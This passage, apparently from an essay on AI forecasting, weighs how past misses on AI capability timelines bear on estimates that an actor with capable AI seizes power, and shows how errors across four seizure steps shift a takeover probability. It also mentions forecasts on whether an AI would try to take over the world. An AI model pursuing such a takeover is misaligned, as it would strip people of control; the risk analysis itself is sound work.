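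The misses were mostly about how soon AI would reach some level of ability, so they don't justify raising every input. They are a good reason to take rapid progress more seriously, but a much weaker reason to expect one developer to get far ahead of the others. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on growth or employment, even though its abilities arrived early. This gives little reason to raise the chance that an actor with very capable AI could quickly use it to gain power.

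Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If all four seizure steps in the sceptical column were too low by a factor of 1.5, the chance of a seizure would be about 4%, not 0.8%. If they were too high by the same factor, it would be below 0.2%. Todd could check his FrontierMath forecast against a published score, and it was off by a factor of almost three with months of the year still to go. Nobody has ever scored a forecast about whether an AI would try to take over the world, and the Metaculus question isn't due to resolve until 2050.
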